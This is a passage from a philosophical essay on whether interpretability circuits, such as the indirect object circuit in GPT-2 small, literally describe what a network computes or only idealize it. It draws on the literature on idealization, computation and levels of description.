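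This dispute matters less for circuits than one might expect, because neither side gives much support to realism. Potochnik herself insists that explanations need some kind of accuracy, and that it is simply false that any real gas consists of non-interacting points. If the three-step algorithm for finding "Mary" is an idealization of her kind, it could be the most illuminating explanation anyone has of GPT-2 small's answer and still not be what the network does. (Unless, that is, an idealized description of a computation can also be literally true, which is a separate question.)

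### Classifying the steps of circuit analysis

The published diagram of the indirect object circuit is an abstraction because it shows 26 attention heads and omits the other 118. Omitting a head doesn't imply that it does nothing, so residual error shows only that the diagram is incomplete. The diagram would become false if someone added the claim that only these 26 heads matter.

To run the circuit, researchers replace the other heads with averages. Those heads then stop responding to the sentence, unlike any head in the intact network. The result is a second system, an idealization in Norton's sense, which researchers can run instead of having to imagine. Faithfulness scores compare this substitute with the network, so the residual error is mainly evidence against the claim that the two behave alike. Averages, resampled activity and trained constants each create a different substitute,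 so it makes sense that the same 26 heads get different scores with each method.

A label such as "copies names" describes a head in the actual network, so an inexact label is an approximation. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately, and residual error in the whole circuit is hardly relevant to their result. A circuit could score badly because it lacks important heads, even if every label in it is accurate.

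The three-step algorithm can be an approximation or an idealization, depending on how people use it. It is an approximation when they use it to describe GPT-2 small loosely. It is an idealization when they write it out as a short program, because the program is a separate system that follows the steps exactly. Norton's warning about moving from formula to system then applies. If both names in a sentence repeat, the program has no name left to output, whereas the network usually still prefers the right one. Like the brick in water, the program fails on these sentences, although it can stand in for the network on the original templates.

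Researchers use ablation only as a measuring technique, and nobody believes the other heads are really constant. But researchers also draw conclusions about the intact network from how the ablated one behaves, and those conclusions follow only if holding the other heads constant makes no relevant difference.

### Whether the omitted heads make a difference

This is Strevens's criterion, and the answer depends on what we are trying to explain. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Collin Rice describes the usual check as replacing the false assumption with a correct one and seeing whether the model's predictions barely change. The circuit does reasonably well on the average logit difference, and very well on the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right.

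The circuit does badly on the network's mistakes, most of which Zhang and colleagues could reproduce only by restoring some of the omitted heads. Those heads made a difference to the network's output of "Courtney", so an account that holds them constant distorts factors that a minimalist should describe correctly.

Restricting the circuit to sentences that GPT-2 small gets right is closer to listing exceptions than to stating where the algorithm applies, because we have to run the network to find out which sentences those are. The ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but physicists can still use it because they can measure the pressure before deciding whether to trust the law. A better condition for the circuit would mention some feature of the sentence, perhaps a property of the object that changes hands. Zhang and colleagues showed that the object matters but did not find the property,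 so we can't yet state such a condition.

Redundancy also causes trouble for the criterion, because it can hide a component's contribution. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, the backup heads made up for most of the loss. Judged by ablation alone, the Name Mover Heads would seem to make little difference, although they do much of the copying when the network is intact. The minimalist view, as Sullivan presents it, has a better test, which is whether a factor is needed to derive the outcome from the starting conditions and the causal laws. A derivation that follows what the intact network does has to include the Name Mover Heads, so they count. By the same reasoning, a small ablation effect doesn't prove that a head left out of a circuit is irrelevant.

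Rice (2019) raises a more basic objection in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*. Many accounts of modelling assume that we can divide a model into accurate and inaccurate parts, then excuse the inaccurate parts as irrelevant. Rice argues that this division requires assumptions that models often don't meet. Context distortion is an example of this problem, since ablating heads outside the circuit also disturbs the part that was supposed to be accurate.

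According to *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation*, explanations throughout the life sciences intentionally misrepresent causal relations among the parts of a mechanism, even though several philosophers who favor such explanations say they should represent difference-makers accurately. This gives some reason to think that the philosophers' requirement is too strict for mechanisms. But it would do little to justify a circuit that misses the cause of the particular answer we asked about.

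### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that simplified explanations of complex models are unreliable in principle. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is mainly about post-hoc explanations, in which a second, simpler model imitates the original. For example, a popular method called LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the original model's decision changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

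Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its users can't tell which cases those are. When the stakes are high, she recommends building models that people can understand from the start.

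*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) turns the first part of this argument into a theorem. It measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function and so would have the same complexity. An explanation that is less complex than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input.

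The proof is sound, but it rules out less than Rudin's slogan implies. It applies only to explanations shorter than the shortest program for the model's function, and that program may be far shorter than the network. For example, a network with a million weights that only added numbers would have a short, fully accurate explanation. The unavoidable error might also be confined to a single input, or to inputs outside the task, since Rao shows that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler and still accurate there. Circuits usually describe one task, so the theorem doesn't prove that they must have error on that task. This measure of complexity also depends only on the model's input-output function, so it cannot distinguish the algorithm a network runs from another that produces the same outputs.

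Rudin also objects that a model can roughly imitate another's outputs while using different information. The news organisation ProPublica made a linear model of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. This objection applies less to circuits than to LIME, because circuits consist of the network's own heads and researchers intervene on those heads directly. The human-readable interpretation of a circuit is more open to the objection than the circuit itself, because people supply the interpretation.

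Several philosophers have answered Rudin by appealing to idealization. Will Fleisher, in *Idealization and Explainable AI*, argues that these methods should aim to help people understand a decision, and that an explanation model can do this as an idealized representation of the original. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rejects the requirement that understanding rest entirely on truths. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed relies on a strictly false theory, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Páez adopts Elgin's phrase "true enough", but requires an explanation model to be as faithful as possible, with its limits stated openly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise defends justified understanding "within bounded approximations".

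These are good replies to the charge that any falsehood disqualifies an explanation, but they are not much help to a realist about circuits. If we can understand a network through a description that isn't true of it, then understanding it through a circuit is no evidence that it runs the circuit's algorithm.

Sullivan's reply is more demanding. She accepts that a model can contain falsehoods, but wants researchers to check whether each distortion is harmless. In 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the shortcut. Sullivan applied the minimalist standard to the leading explanation methods, including LIME and its relatives, and found that they often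 failed in a comparable way. The circuit with averaged heads resembles the nitrogen model if we use it to explain why GPT-2 small makes mistakes, because the simplification affects what we are trying to explain.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) treat Rudin's complaint that post-hoc methods lack detail as a reason to study how a network's parts work together. They describe an image model, CLIP, that identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as important would not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to the words for them, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. This account was partial and not perfectly faithful, but it supports predictions about new cases. Kästner and Crook hope, however, for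 an explanation of a network's entire functional organisation, which no circuit for a single task provides.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue for a further limit on what a faithful explanation can establish. They consider scientists who train a network on data, explain the network, and then draw conclusions about the world. In their view, the last step doesn't follow even if the network is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful, because neither property establishes that the network works the way the world does. They apply this argument to circuits too, which provide more information than a list of important features would, but still only about the network.

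A circuit researcher can accept this, since the claim at issue is about the network. But Oh and Jin's reason, that one system can track another's outputs without sharing its structure, applies equally to an interpretation and a network. Even if a three-step program agreed with GPT-2 small on every sentence, the network might not take those three steps. Intervening on the heads gives much stronger evidence about whether it does than comparing outputs.

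The same weakness affects an otherwise useful test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns explanations into predictors and measures how well they predict. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model trained directly on the data scored 0.900. The predictors derived from explanations scored almost as well as the black box. This result counts somewhat against Rudin's advice to abandon black boxes, but, as the paper acknowledges, a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

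### Putting the detail back

One way to test whether an idealization is harmless is to remove it gradually. The philosopher Ernan McMullin proposed this method, now called de-idealization, in 1985. *Explaining with Models* (Jebeile and Kennedy, 2015) sets out a strong version, in which a model explains something only if removing its idealizations would make it more accurate and so improve the explanation. John Earman added a related rule that we shouldn't count an effect as genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations.

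The ideal gas law passes this test. The van der Waals equation adds one constant for the attraction between particles and another for the space they take up, and setting both to zero gives back the ideal law. Luo and Chua (2026) point out in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the fuller equation is still idealized, but it is more accurate and, unlike the ideal law, predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

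Norton's falling body also passes, at least early in the fall. After one second, the first term of the series gives 9.8 m/s, the first two give 9.31, and the first three give 9.326, which matches the true speed to three decimal places. After 30 seconds, the true speed is 93.1 m/s. The first term gives 294, adding the second gives −147, which would mean the body was moving upwards, and adding the third gives 294 again. The series eventually reaches the true speed, but the first two corrections bring it no closer. Restoring detail step by step is a fair test only where the corrections are small or we can calculate enough of them.

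Critics have doubted that scientists can de-idealize in the way the test requires. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, call the idea of simply reversing the simplifications "overly simplified and frequently misguided", and others object that nobody has a complete description of the world to return to. Luo and Chua accept the last point but think it is enough to show that a model is close in the relevant respects to another that we have reason to think is more realistic.

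Interpretability researchers are unusually well placed here because they have the complete description of the network in its weights, and can restore one head or a hundred. But heads compensate for one another, and some push the output away from the right answer, so restoring one without the heads it interacts with could make the match worse, as the second term does for the falling body.

The work of Zhang and colleagues can serve as a test of this kind, although they did not design it as one. The heads they restored acted largely through the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, so the original mechanism remained after the missing detail was added back, as Earman's rule requires. The Backup Name Mover Heads satisfy the rule less well, since their copying is more a feature of the damaged network than of the intact one.

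Restoring the heads has improved the circuit much more than the interpretation of its algorithm. "Remove every repeated name" becomes something like "suppress a repeated name, by an amount that depends partly on the object". The van der Waals constants have a physical meaning, and physicists can measure them for a new gas, but nobody can yet predict how much a given object will weaken the suppression.

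When there is no smooth path back to the detailed system, Luo and Chua suggest other checks. One is to see whether a feature also appears in a model built on different assumptions. Physicists suspected that the singularities in early models of black holes came from assuming perfect symmetry, until Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved theorems that predicted singularities without it. A comparable check for a circuit would be whether a head appears to do the same job under several kinds of ablation. Another is to compare the model's predictions with measurements, as faithfulness scores do.

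Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom was false but did well on such checks. In the model, the electron travels around the nucleus in a definite orbit. Real electrons don't, but the model closely predicted the Rydberg constant, which governs the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Arnold Sommerfeld then added the effects of relativity, which Bohr had left out, and the improved model accounted for fine splittings in those wavelengths. Luo and Chua take this as justification for using Bohr's model within a limited range. Attention heads differ from Bohr's orbits in that nobody doubts they exist and researchers can set their activity directly. But a description of what the heads do could be mistaken and still become more accurate for a while as people added corrections to it.

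## Whether an idealized computational description can be literally true

In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) argues that computational models of the brain are useful idealizations, like frictionless planes and infinite populations, and that the brain "does not literally compute". He defends scientific realism, the view that science can reasonably aim at true or approximately true descriptions. He also accepts the use of these models, but objects when people assume that what is true of a model is true of the system they are modelling. If his argument also holds for artificial networks, it counts against realism about circuits, however small the residual error becomes.

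### From an idealized description to a false one

The argument has three premises:

1. The formal description of a computation is idealized.
2. No physical system satisfies an idealized description exactly.
3. A system implements a computation only if it satisfies the formal description exactly.

The description is therefore true of the model but not of the physical system. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, combines the second and third premises when he writes that no physical system can implement an idealized characterization. It helps to separate them because someone could accept the first two premises but reject the third, which requires exactness.

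His main example is edge detection. David Marr proposed that early vision finds edges by computing a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian (LoG):

LoG output = ∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point of the image, and G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights. Convolution, written ∗, blurs the image by replacing each point with a weighted average of its surroundings. This reduces small speckles, which derivatives would otherwise exaggerate. The Laplacian, ∇², then adds the second derivatives in the x and y directions. The result crosses zero where the brightness changes fastest, which is often at an edge.

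Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, finds an idealization in each part of the Laplacian of Gaussian (LoG) formula. The image, I, is a continuous, noise-free function, whereas the eye samples light with separate, noisy receptors. The convolution runs over an infinite domain, because a Gaussian never falls to zero. The Laplacian requires infinite precision. Neurons can't meet any of these conditions. In his view, saying that the visual system computes the LoG is like concluding from the ideal gas law that real gas particles never interact, a mistake physicists don't make.

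Another of Kirchhoff's arguments doesn't depend on infinities. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron's signal by its firing rate averaged over many repetitions of an experiment, but no neuron receives that average or sends it on. He concludes that only the scientist receives the averaged signal, so neurons can't be using it to communicate.

### Literal but approximate

Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, replies that computational descriptions involve idealization, but that scientists still mean them literally. On her account, a computational description maps a system's physical states to the inputs and outputs of a function. In an adding device, one state might correspond to 53 and another to 47, and together they cause a state that corresponds to 100. If the mapping holds for enough inputs, the device computes addition. The description is literal because the mapping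 describes how the device's states actually cause one another.

Egan discusses two reasons for calling the LoG description idealized. The first is that it leaves out the setting in which vision normally happens. This is abstraction rather than idealization, since every theory must leave out some context to apply to more than one time and place. The second is noise, which she thinks makes the description approximately true and open to revision. An approximate description can still be meant literally, as when someone says that a room is at 20 degrees and a good thermometer would read 20.3.

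She also thinks the argument proves too much. All physical devices are subject to noise, so if noise stops brains from computing, laptops don't compute either, and there are no physical computers.

Kirchhoff grants that the model may well be approximately true. The two disagree about whether approximate truth is enough for the system to compute the function. He objects that a device could be interpretable as adding without really adding. In the discussion that followed, Egan asked what more there could be to adding than having the right causal organization. Kirchhoff answered that it must also be true that the device computes that function, but this doesn't identify what else adding requires.

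Egan's position is the stronger one here, at least for calculators. An eight-digit calculator can't add 1 to 99,999,999, so it doesn't compute addition over all whole numbers, but it would be strange to deny that it adds. However, several functions can fit the same device, and Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan has yet to explain how she would handle such cases.

Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, worries that the argument would apply well beyond computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the voltage in a firing neuron as changing continuously, although separate ions carry the charge. If the equations give 45 millivolts at some moment, can we say the neuron is at 45 millivolts? Neuroscientists measure these voltages, so it would be odd to deny that neurons have them. Similarly, the total current in a parallel circuit is the sum of the currents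 in its branches. Summing is a mathematical operation on idealized quantities, but the claim still seems to be about the circuit.

Kirchhoff replies by denying that his argument rules out computers. No machine can compute the exact LoG, because it can't store an infinite Gaussian or take an exact derivative, but a machine can compute the LoG to any finite precision we choose. For example, cutting the Gaussian off at four standard deviations from its centre discards about 0.03% of its total weight, and moving the cutoff to five discards only about 0.0004%.

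This is a sensible answer about computers, but it weakens the case against brains computing. If a laptop can compute despite approximating the LoG, idealization can't be what stops neurons from computing. Kirchhoff then relies on the claim that we have no evidence that neural systems compute. That is a claim about the state of neuroscience, and better data could overturn it.

### Tools, keys and constraints

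In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Kirchhoff treats idealizations as tools that are neither true nor false of the world. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, for example, assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. If 60% of the copies of a gene are of one type, the model predicts that 36% of individuals have two copies of that type, 48% have one and 16% have none. Assuming an infinite population removes chance fluctuations, so biologists can use these predictions as a baseline. When a real population departs from it, they can look for a cause such as selection.

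Researchers could use the three-step algorithm for finding "Mary" as a baseline that makes GPT-2 small's departures from it easy to spot. That would be a good use of the algorithm, but they would be giving up the claim that the network runs it.

In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson doubts that descriptions without truth conditions could help anyone reason. We can know not to take a description literally only if we understand what it would mean for it to be true. She suggests that an idealized model might represent its target accurately, provided we don't assume that the two must share features. Egan makes the related point that a colour on a map may stand for a type of terrain or a political territory, or may just make the map easier to read.

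With a suitable key, "remove every repeated name" could accurately describe GPT-2 small. The phrase might mean only that repetition usually lowers a name's score. But under this key the network does not have to remove any names, so the description is accurate because it no longer specifies the algorithm's second step.

Kersten (2024), in *An idealised account of mechanistic computation*, agrees that computational descriptions are idealizations, but thinks that this helps to explain implementation. He defends the mechanistic account of computation, on which a computer is a mechanism whose parts work together to process states according to a rule, and the same rule could operate in silicon or in vacuum tubes. He argues that leaving out physical detail is not enough to produce a computational description. If we ignore a transistor's weight, size and colour, we get a shorter physical description,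 and leaving out more will never produce a 1 or a 0. We also have to treat the remaining properties in a new way, by assigning 1 to the "on" state and 0 to the "off" state, which Kersten counts as idealization.

Kersten holds that even an idealized description can be true or false of a particular device, because the device's physical states limit how we can assign digits to it. A transistor, for example, can serve as part of a logic gate only if it has two stable and distinct states. If it doesn't, the computational description is false of it. Kersten's disagreement with Kirchhoff is partly verbal, because he uses "idealisation" for any modification of the features a model retains, and says in a footnote that the modifications need not be false.

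### What changes when the system is a network

Kirchhoff says that AI systems aren't his target but could have been, since deep networks also rest on many mathematical idealizations. Penguin Random House's description of his follow-up book, *The Idealized Brain*, lists deep learning and explainable AI among the book's subjects.

But the gap between a network and a circuit's algorithm differs in kind from the one between neurons and the LoG. The computer that runs GPT-2 small is a noisy physical device, and philosophers can argue about whether it literally computes. The network itself is a program, a finite list of numbers and a fixed series of operations on them. These operations differ slightly from textbook arithmetic. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Still, the rounding rules determine the result exactly.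 A different machine may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different final digits, but each order is also an exact procedure.

The three-step algorithm is also exact. When it outputs "Sara" and GPT-2 small outputs "Courtney", the mismatch is between two formal objects, and physical noise does not cause it.

This removes most of the argument from infinite precision. A machine could carry out the three steps exactly, so they could be literally true of some network, and whether they are true of GPT-2 small is an empirical question. Some circuit algorithms involve continuous quantities, such as the waves in the Fourier strategy for modular addition, which a network can only approximate. A programmer can keep improving a program for the LoG until it is accurate "to any precision we choose", but a trained network's weights are fixed, and so are its departures from the algorithm.

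Egan's warning about abolishing computers is also unpersuasive here. If GPT-2 small doesn't run the three steps, it still computes its own, much longer program, and laptops are still computers. Her appeal to approximate truth also needs a different justification, because noise explains why a noisy device's description is inexact, whereas the network's departures are systematic, and Zhang and colleagues traced many of them to particular heads. Egan requires her mapping to hold over "a sufficient range of inputs". GPT-2 small nearly always chooses the right name, but her account doesn't settle whether that is sufficient. Her account is also about which function a system computes, while a circuit's algorithm is a further claim about the steps it uses to compute that function.

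Maley distinguishes building a computational model of something from claiming that the thing computes, and the same distinction applies to neural networks. Astrophysicists simulate galaxies without supposing that galaxies compute anything. Engineers can even simulate how heat flows through a computer, although the heat flow is not one of the computer's computations. GPT-2 small does compute, but an algorithm that predicts its answers could still be only a model of it, rather than the algorithm it runs.

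Kirchhoff's question about what receives a signal is worth asking about networks, and researchers can often answer it by intervening. When Wang and colleagues altered the signals from the S-Inhibition Heads, the name the model favoured changed, so later parts of the network do use those signals. The averages that researchers insert during mean ablation are more like Kirchhoff's averaged firing rates, because no head receives them when the network runs normally.

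The three-step algorithm treats repetition as a yes-or-no matter. By Kersten's constraint, the network's signal for "repeated" should then work like a digit, with later heads responding in the same way whenever it is present. But Zhang and colleagues found that which object changes hands can alter how the signal affects the choice of name. Describing the signal as a digit is therefore false of the sentences where this difference matters.

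### Faulty machines

A realist might reply that these mismatches are just mistakes. If a damaged calculator gives 90 for 53 + 47, we still call it an adding machine, because its makers designed it to add. Perhaps GPT-2 small runs the three steps and sometimes gets them wrong.

*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that a damaged calculator that wrongly answers 90 is still computing addition. It distinguishes the function a system actually computes from the one it should compute. What a system actually computes depends only on its internal organization, including how it would respond to inputs it never gets. A designer's intentions, evolutionary history, a role in a larger system or something else outside the system determines what it should compute. A system miscomputes when the two functions differ. The calculator's design therefore explains why 90 is wrong,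 but it doesn't show that the damaged calculator is computing addition. If the damage has changed how the machine works, it is computing a different function from the one it should.

The design can't also determine what a faulty device computes, as Tucker shows with an example. Suppose a device is designed to treat anything up to 3 volts as 0 and anything above 5 volts as 1, but a fault makes it treat everything up to 6 volts alike. It receives two inputs of 6 volts and produces 3 volts. According to the design, it has computed f(1, 1) = 0. But this implies that the device treats 6 volts differently from 3, which the faulty device doesn't do. Tucker instead describes its behaviour as f(0, 0) = 0. Researchers would make a similar mistake if they labelled a head's activity "name repeated" only because the algorithm needs that label at that point.

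Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further and denies that miscomputation ever happens. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. If a fault makes an AND gate behave like an OR gate, he accepts that the component has malfunctioned but thinks it is computing OR correctly. He attributes other supposed miscomputations to mistakes by designers, manufacturers, programmers or users. By this reasoning, a network on working hardware never miscomputes, because it always does what its weights determine. Tucker and Dewhurst disagree about whether to use the word "miscomputation", but on either view, calling a network's departure from an algorithm an error doesn't show that the network was running that algorithm.

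One defence remains, which is that the 26 heads may be disposed to remove repeated names while other heads sometimes interfere. Tucker sets aside cases where something interferes with a disposition, as when Styrofoam packaging stops a vase from breaking without making it less fragile. Some evidence supports this defence, since the circuit on its own chose the right name in most of the sentences that the full model got wrong. But the interfering heads are part of GPT-2 small, whereas the packaging isn't part of the vase, so the defence would show at most that a component runs the algorithm when the rest of the network doesn't interfere.

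### Where a standard could come from

We could still use a standard of correctness to decide which of a network's departures from the idealized description count as errors. A calculator's standard comes from its design, but nobody designs the algorithm that a trained network ends up with. The obvious substitutes for a design are the training objective, the training history and how people use the network.

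A network that has learned a shortcut is a good test of all of them. A small network trained only on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name always comes first, could learn to output whichever name appears first. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would then output "John".

The training objective was to predict the last name in the training sentences, which the network does perfectly. "Output the first name" and "output the name that isn't repeated" score equally well on those sentences, so the objective doesn't favour either rule. Under that objective, "John" isn't an error on the new sentence until someone supplies the right answer, and that person would be relying on their knowledge of English or on what the designers wanted. GPT-2's objective was to predict text, which sets a standard for the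 probabilities of words but doesn't require any particular steps.

Training history is the closest thing a network has to evolutionary history. Training strengthened the weights that track a name's position because they reduced the loss. On that basis, the network is supposed to output the first name, and "John" is correct. We could more generously say that training selected those weights for finding the recipient, but the recipient came first in every training sentence, so we can't choose between the two descriptions from the history alone.

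Dewhurst discusses a similar situation in psychiatry, which the philosopher Justin Garson calls a developmental mismatch. A child who learns to be aggressive to cope with an abusive home may later be diagnosed with conduct disorder, although nothing in the child has malfunctioned. The behaviour suited the old environment but not the new one. The shortcut network is a fairly close parallel. The network's training history would give a more definite standard if something damaged the network after training, for example by corrupting its weights file, because we could then compare the damaged network with the trained one. But by that standard, whatever training produced is correct, including shortcuts.

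What people use the network for gives the clearest standard for judging its output. If they rely on it to name the recipient, "John" is wrong. But Tucker reports the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's condition that a device can acquire a function through use only if it, or at least properly working devices of its kind, can perform that function. A rock, for example, can't acquire the function of running Minecraft. A network that tracks only position can't find the unrepeated name, so it counts as failing at that job only if other networks of its kind could do it. That depends on whether its kind includes every network with the same architecture or only those with the same weights. The standard also depends on the user. Someone who wanted the first name in each sentence would accept "John", and Tucker allows that a device may miscompute by one standard and not by another.

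People's use of a network sets a standard for its answers, not for how it reaches them. People who rely on a calculator don't care whether it carries digits or looks up sums in a table. The calculator's design specifies the method, so an engineer can use it to identify a faulty step even when two faults cancel out and the total is right. If an engineer had set a network's weights by hand to carry out the three steps, that network would also have a standard for its method, but GPT-2 small has no such design. "Courtney" is the wrong answer to the question of who was given the bone, but it isn't a failure to remove a repeated name, because nobody required the network to remove one.

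## Levels that hold exactly and levels that hold approximately

A conventional computer programmed to remove every repeated name from a sentence will reliably carry out those steps, because engineers designed the hardware so that the program determines what happens next, whatever the electrons do in detail. Nobody designed GPT-2 small to work this way, but training could have produced something similar. A circuit's algorithm would then describe the network as fully as a program describes a computer. Training could also have produced a network that the algorithm describes only approximately.

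### Why a program describes a computer completely

*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) describes a computer as a stack of levels. At the circuit level, electrical components act on currents and voltages. At the logic level above it, gates operate on bits, and at a higher level still, a program operates on symbols. Each level has its own laws and is closed, meaning that a description of the machine at that level, together with its starting state and inputs, completely determines its behaviour at that level.

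Logic gates show how engineers achieve this. In a once-standard family of chips, a gate treats an input of up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and an input of at least 2 volts as a 1. But each gate sends out at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. A signal can therefore pick up 0.4 volts of interference on its way to the next gate without changing the bit, and that gate then sends out a clean signal of its own. One 0 may be 0.1 volts and another 0.3, but the difference has no effect on any later bit. In symbols:

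b(F(V)) = G(b(V))

V is the set of voltages in the machine, F is how physics changes them in one clock tick, b converts voltages to bits, and G is the logical rule the engineers intended. The left side runs the physics and then reads off the bits, while the right side reads off the bits and then applies the rule. If the two sides agree for every V that occurs in normal use, the rule leaves out nothing that affects the bits.

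Newell points out that an arbitrary electrical circuit has no logic level. In a guitar amplifier, for example, the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 volts changes the output, so a description in 0s and 1s would discard information we need to predict what the amplifier does next. He therefore treats his levels as facts about the machine, not just as points of view.

Newell calls all computer levels approximations, because hardware errors can produce behaviour that the program doesn't explain, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. But such faults are rare in a working machine.

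The arithmetic that GPT-2 small performs is also a closed level. Given the activations in one layer, the weights determine the activations in the next, so we don't need to know the voltages in the hardware. The question is whether there is another closed level above the arithmetic, at which the network runs the circuit's algorithm.

The knowledge level, which Newell proposed as a top level, shows that a level can be useful without being closed. At this level, we describe an agent by its goals and what it knows, and predict that it will choose actions it knows will achieve its goals. This works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but badly for predicting whether they remember a phone number they have just looked up.

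Sometimes a knowledge-level description makes no prediction. In Newell's example, a short story, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. We could know everything the princess knows and wants and still be unable to say which door she chose. Newell accepts that whole ranges of behaviour may be unpredictable in this way, and that we can explain them only at the symbol level. The three-step algorithm for finding "Mary" similarly gives no answer when both names repeat.

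### Parts that are nearly independent

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, described "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts are almost independent even if nobody designed them to be. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, the temperature within each room will even out after several hours, but the rooms will still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

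Simon represents the building as a table of numbers. Each number rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most a small value ε.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, and each cubicle shares a wall with one in the other room. Let the rate be 1 per hour within a room and 0.02 per hour between rooms. One room starts with its cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and the other has both at 10. After three hours, both cubicles in the first room are at about 19.4 degrees and both in the second are at about 10.6. If we treated the rooms as separate, we would predict 20 and 10, which is fairly close. After five days, the same prediction is off by about 5 degrees in each room, because both rooms are at almost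 exactly 15.

Over long periods, we can use a different simplification and track only each room's average temperature, because Simon found that the parts of a nearly decomposable system then affect one another only in aggregate. Early on, the averages can mislead us if only some of a room's cubicles touch the next room, because the heat that crosses the wall depends on the temperature of those cubicles.

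For a language model, the short run is a single prediction and the long run is the text it writes, because each token it outputs becomes part of its next input. If a circuit picked a different token from the full network 1% of the time, and these differences were independent, it would match the network throughout a 100-token passage only 37% of the time. After the first difference, the two would be continuing different texts. A circuit could therefore describe a single prediction well but a long answer poorly, and the usual faithfulness scores test only the single prediction.

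Simon also suspected that nearly decomposable systems might seem common partly because people find other complex systems too hard to understand. Circuit research could have the same bias. Researchers are more likely to publish a circuit if it is small, so published circuits may make networks look more decomposable than they are.

### Smolensky's approximate rules

Cognitive scientists argued about a similar question in the 1980s. They had usually modelled thinking as a program that applies rules to symbols, but connectionists used networks of simple units. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that the exact laws of such a network are the equations for its units, and that rules stated in everyday concepts describe it only approximately, at least when it models intuition and not consciously following instructions. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges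 for Connectionism*, thought this conjecture especially worth exploring, even though he was a leading figure in symbolic AI.

Smolensky's clearest example is a network that he and a colleague built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change when a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others represent combinations that physics allows, such as changes in current, voltage and resistance that obey Ohm's law. Each connection is a soft constraint, which pushes the answer towards consistency but can't guarantee it. The units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles, and parts of the answer become fixed in much the same order as a rule-based program would work them out.

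If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it is certain to reach the right answer. Its answers then fit Ohm's law exactly, although no part of the network contains the law as a rule. The network is more likely to make mistakes if it has too little time. If the information it receives is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means breaking Ohm's law.

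Smolensky distinguishes implementation from what he calls refinement. A network implements a program if the program exactly describes what the network does at the higher level. A network refines a symbolic theory if we can derive from the laws of its units that the theory is approximately correct under certain conditions. He compares refinement to how Newtonian mechanics follows approximately from quantum physics for large, slow objects. We also learn from the derivation when to trust the approximation. For networks, the conditions might include unlimited time, very strong connections or stored patterns that don't overlap.

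Refinement is a stricter standard than a good faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues measured how well their circuit performed on sentences from their templates, but they did not derive the three steps from GPT-2 small's weights or show when the steps must hold.

### The rival views

Smolensky rejected two views more extreme than his own. Implementationalists hold that a successful network runs a symbolic program on unusual hardware. On this view, the program describes the network exactly, and cognitive scientists can ignore its units, just as programmers can ignore voltages. Eliminativists want to drop symbolic descriptions altogether.

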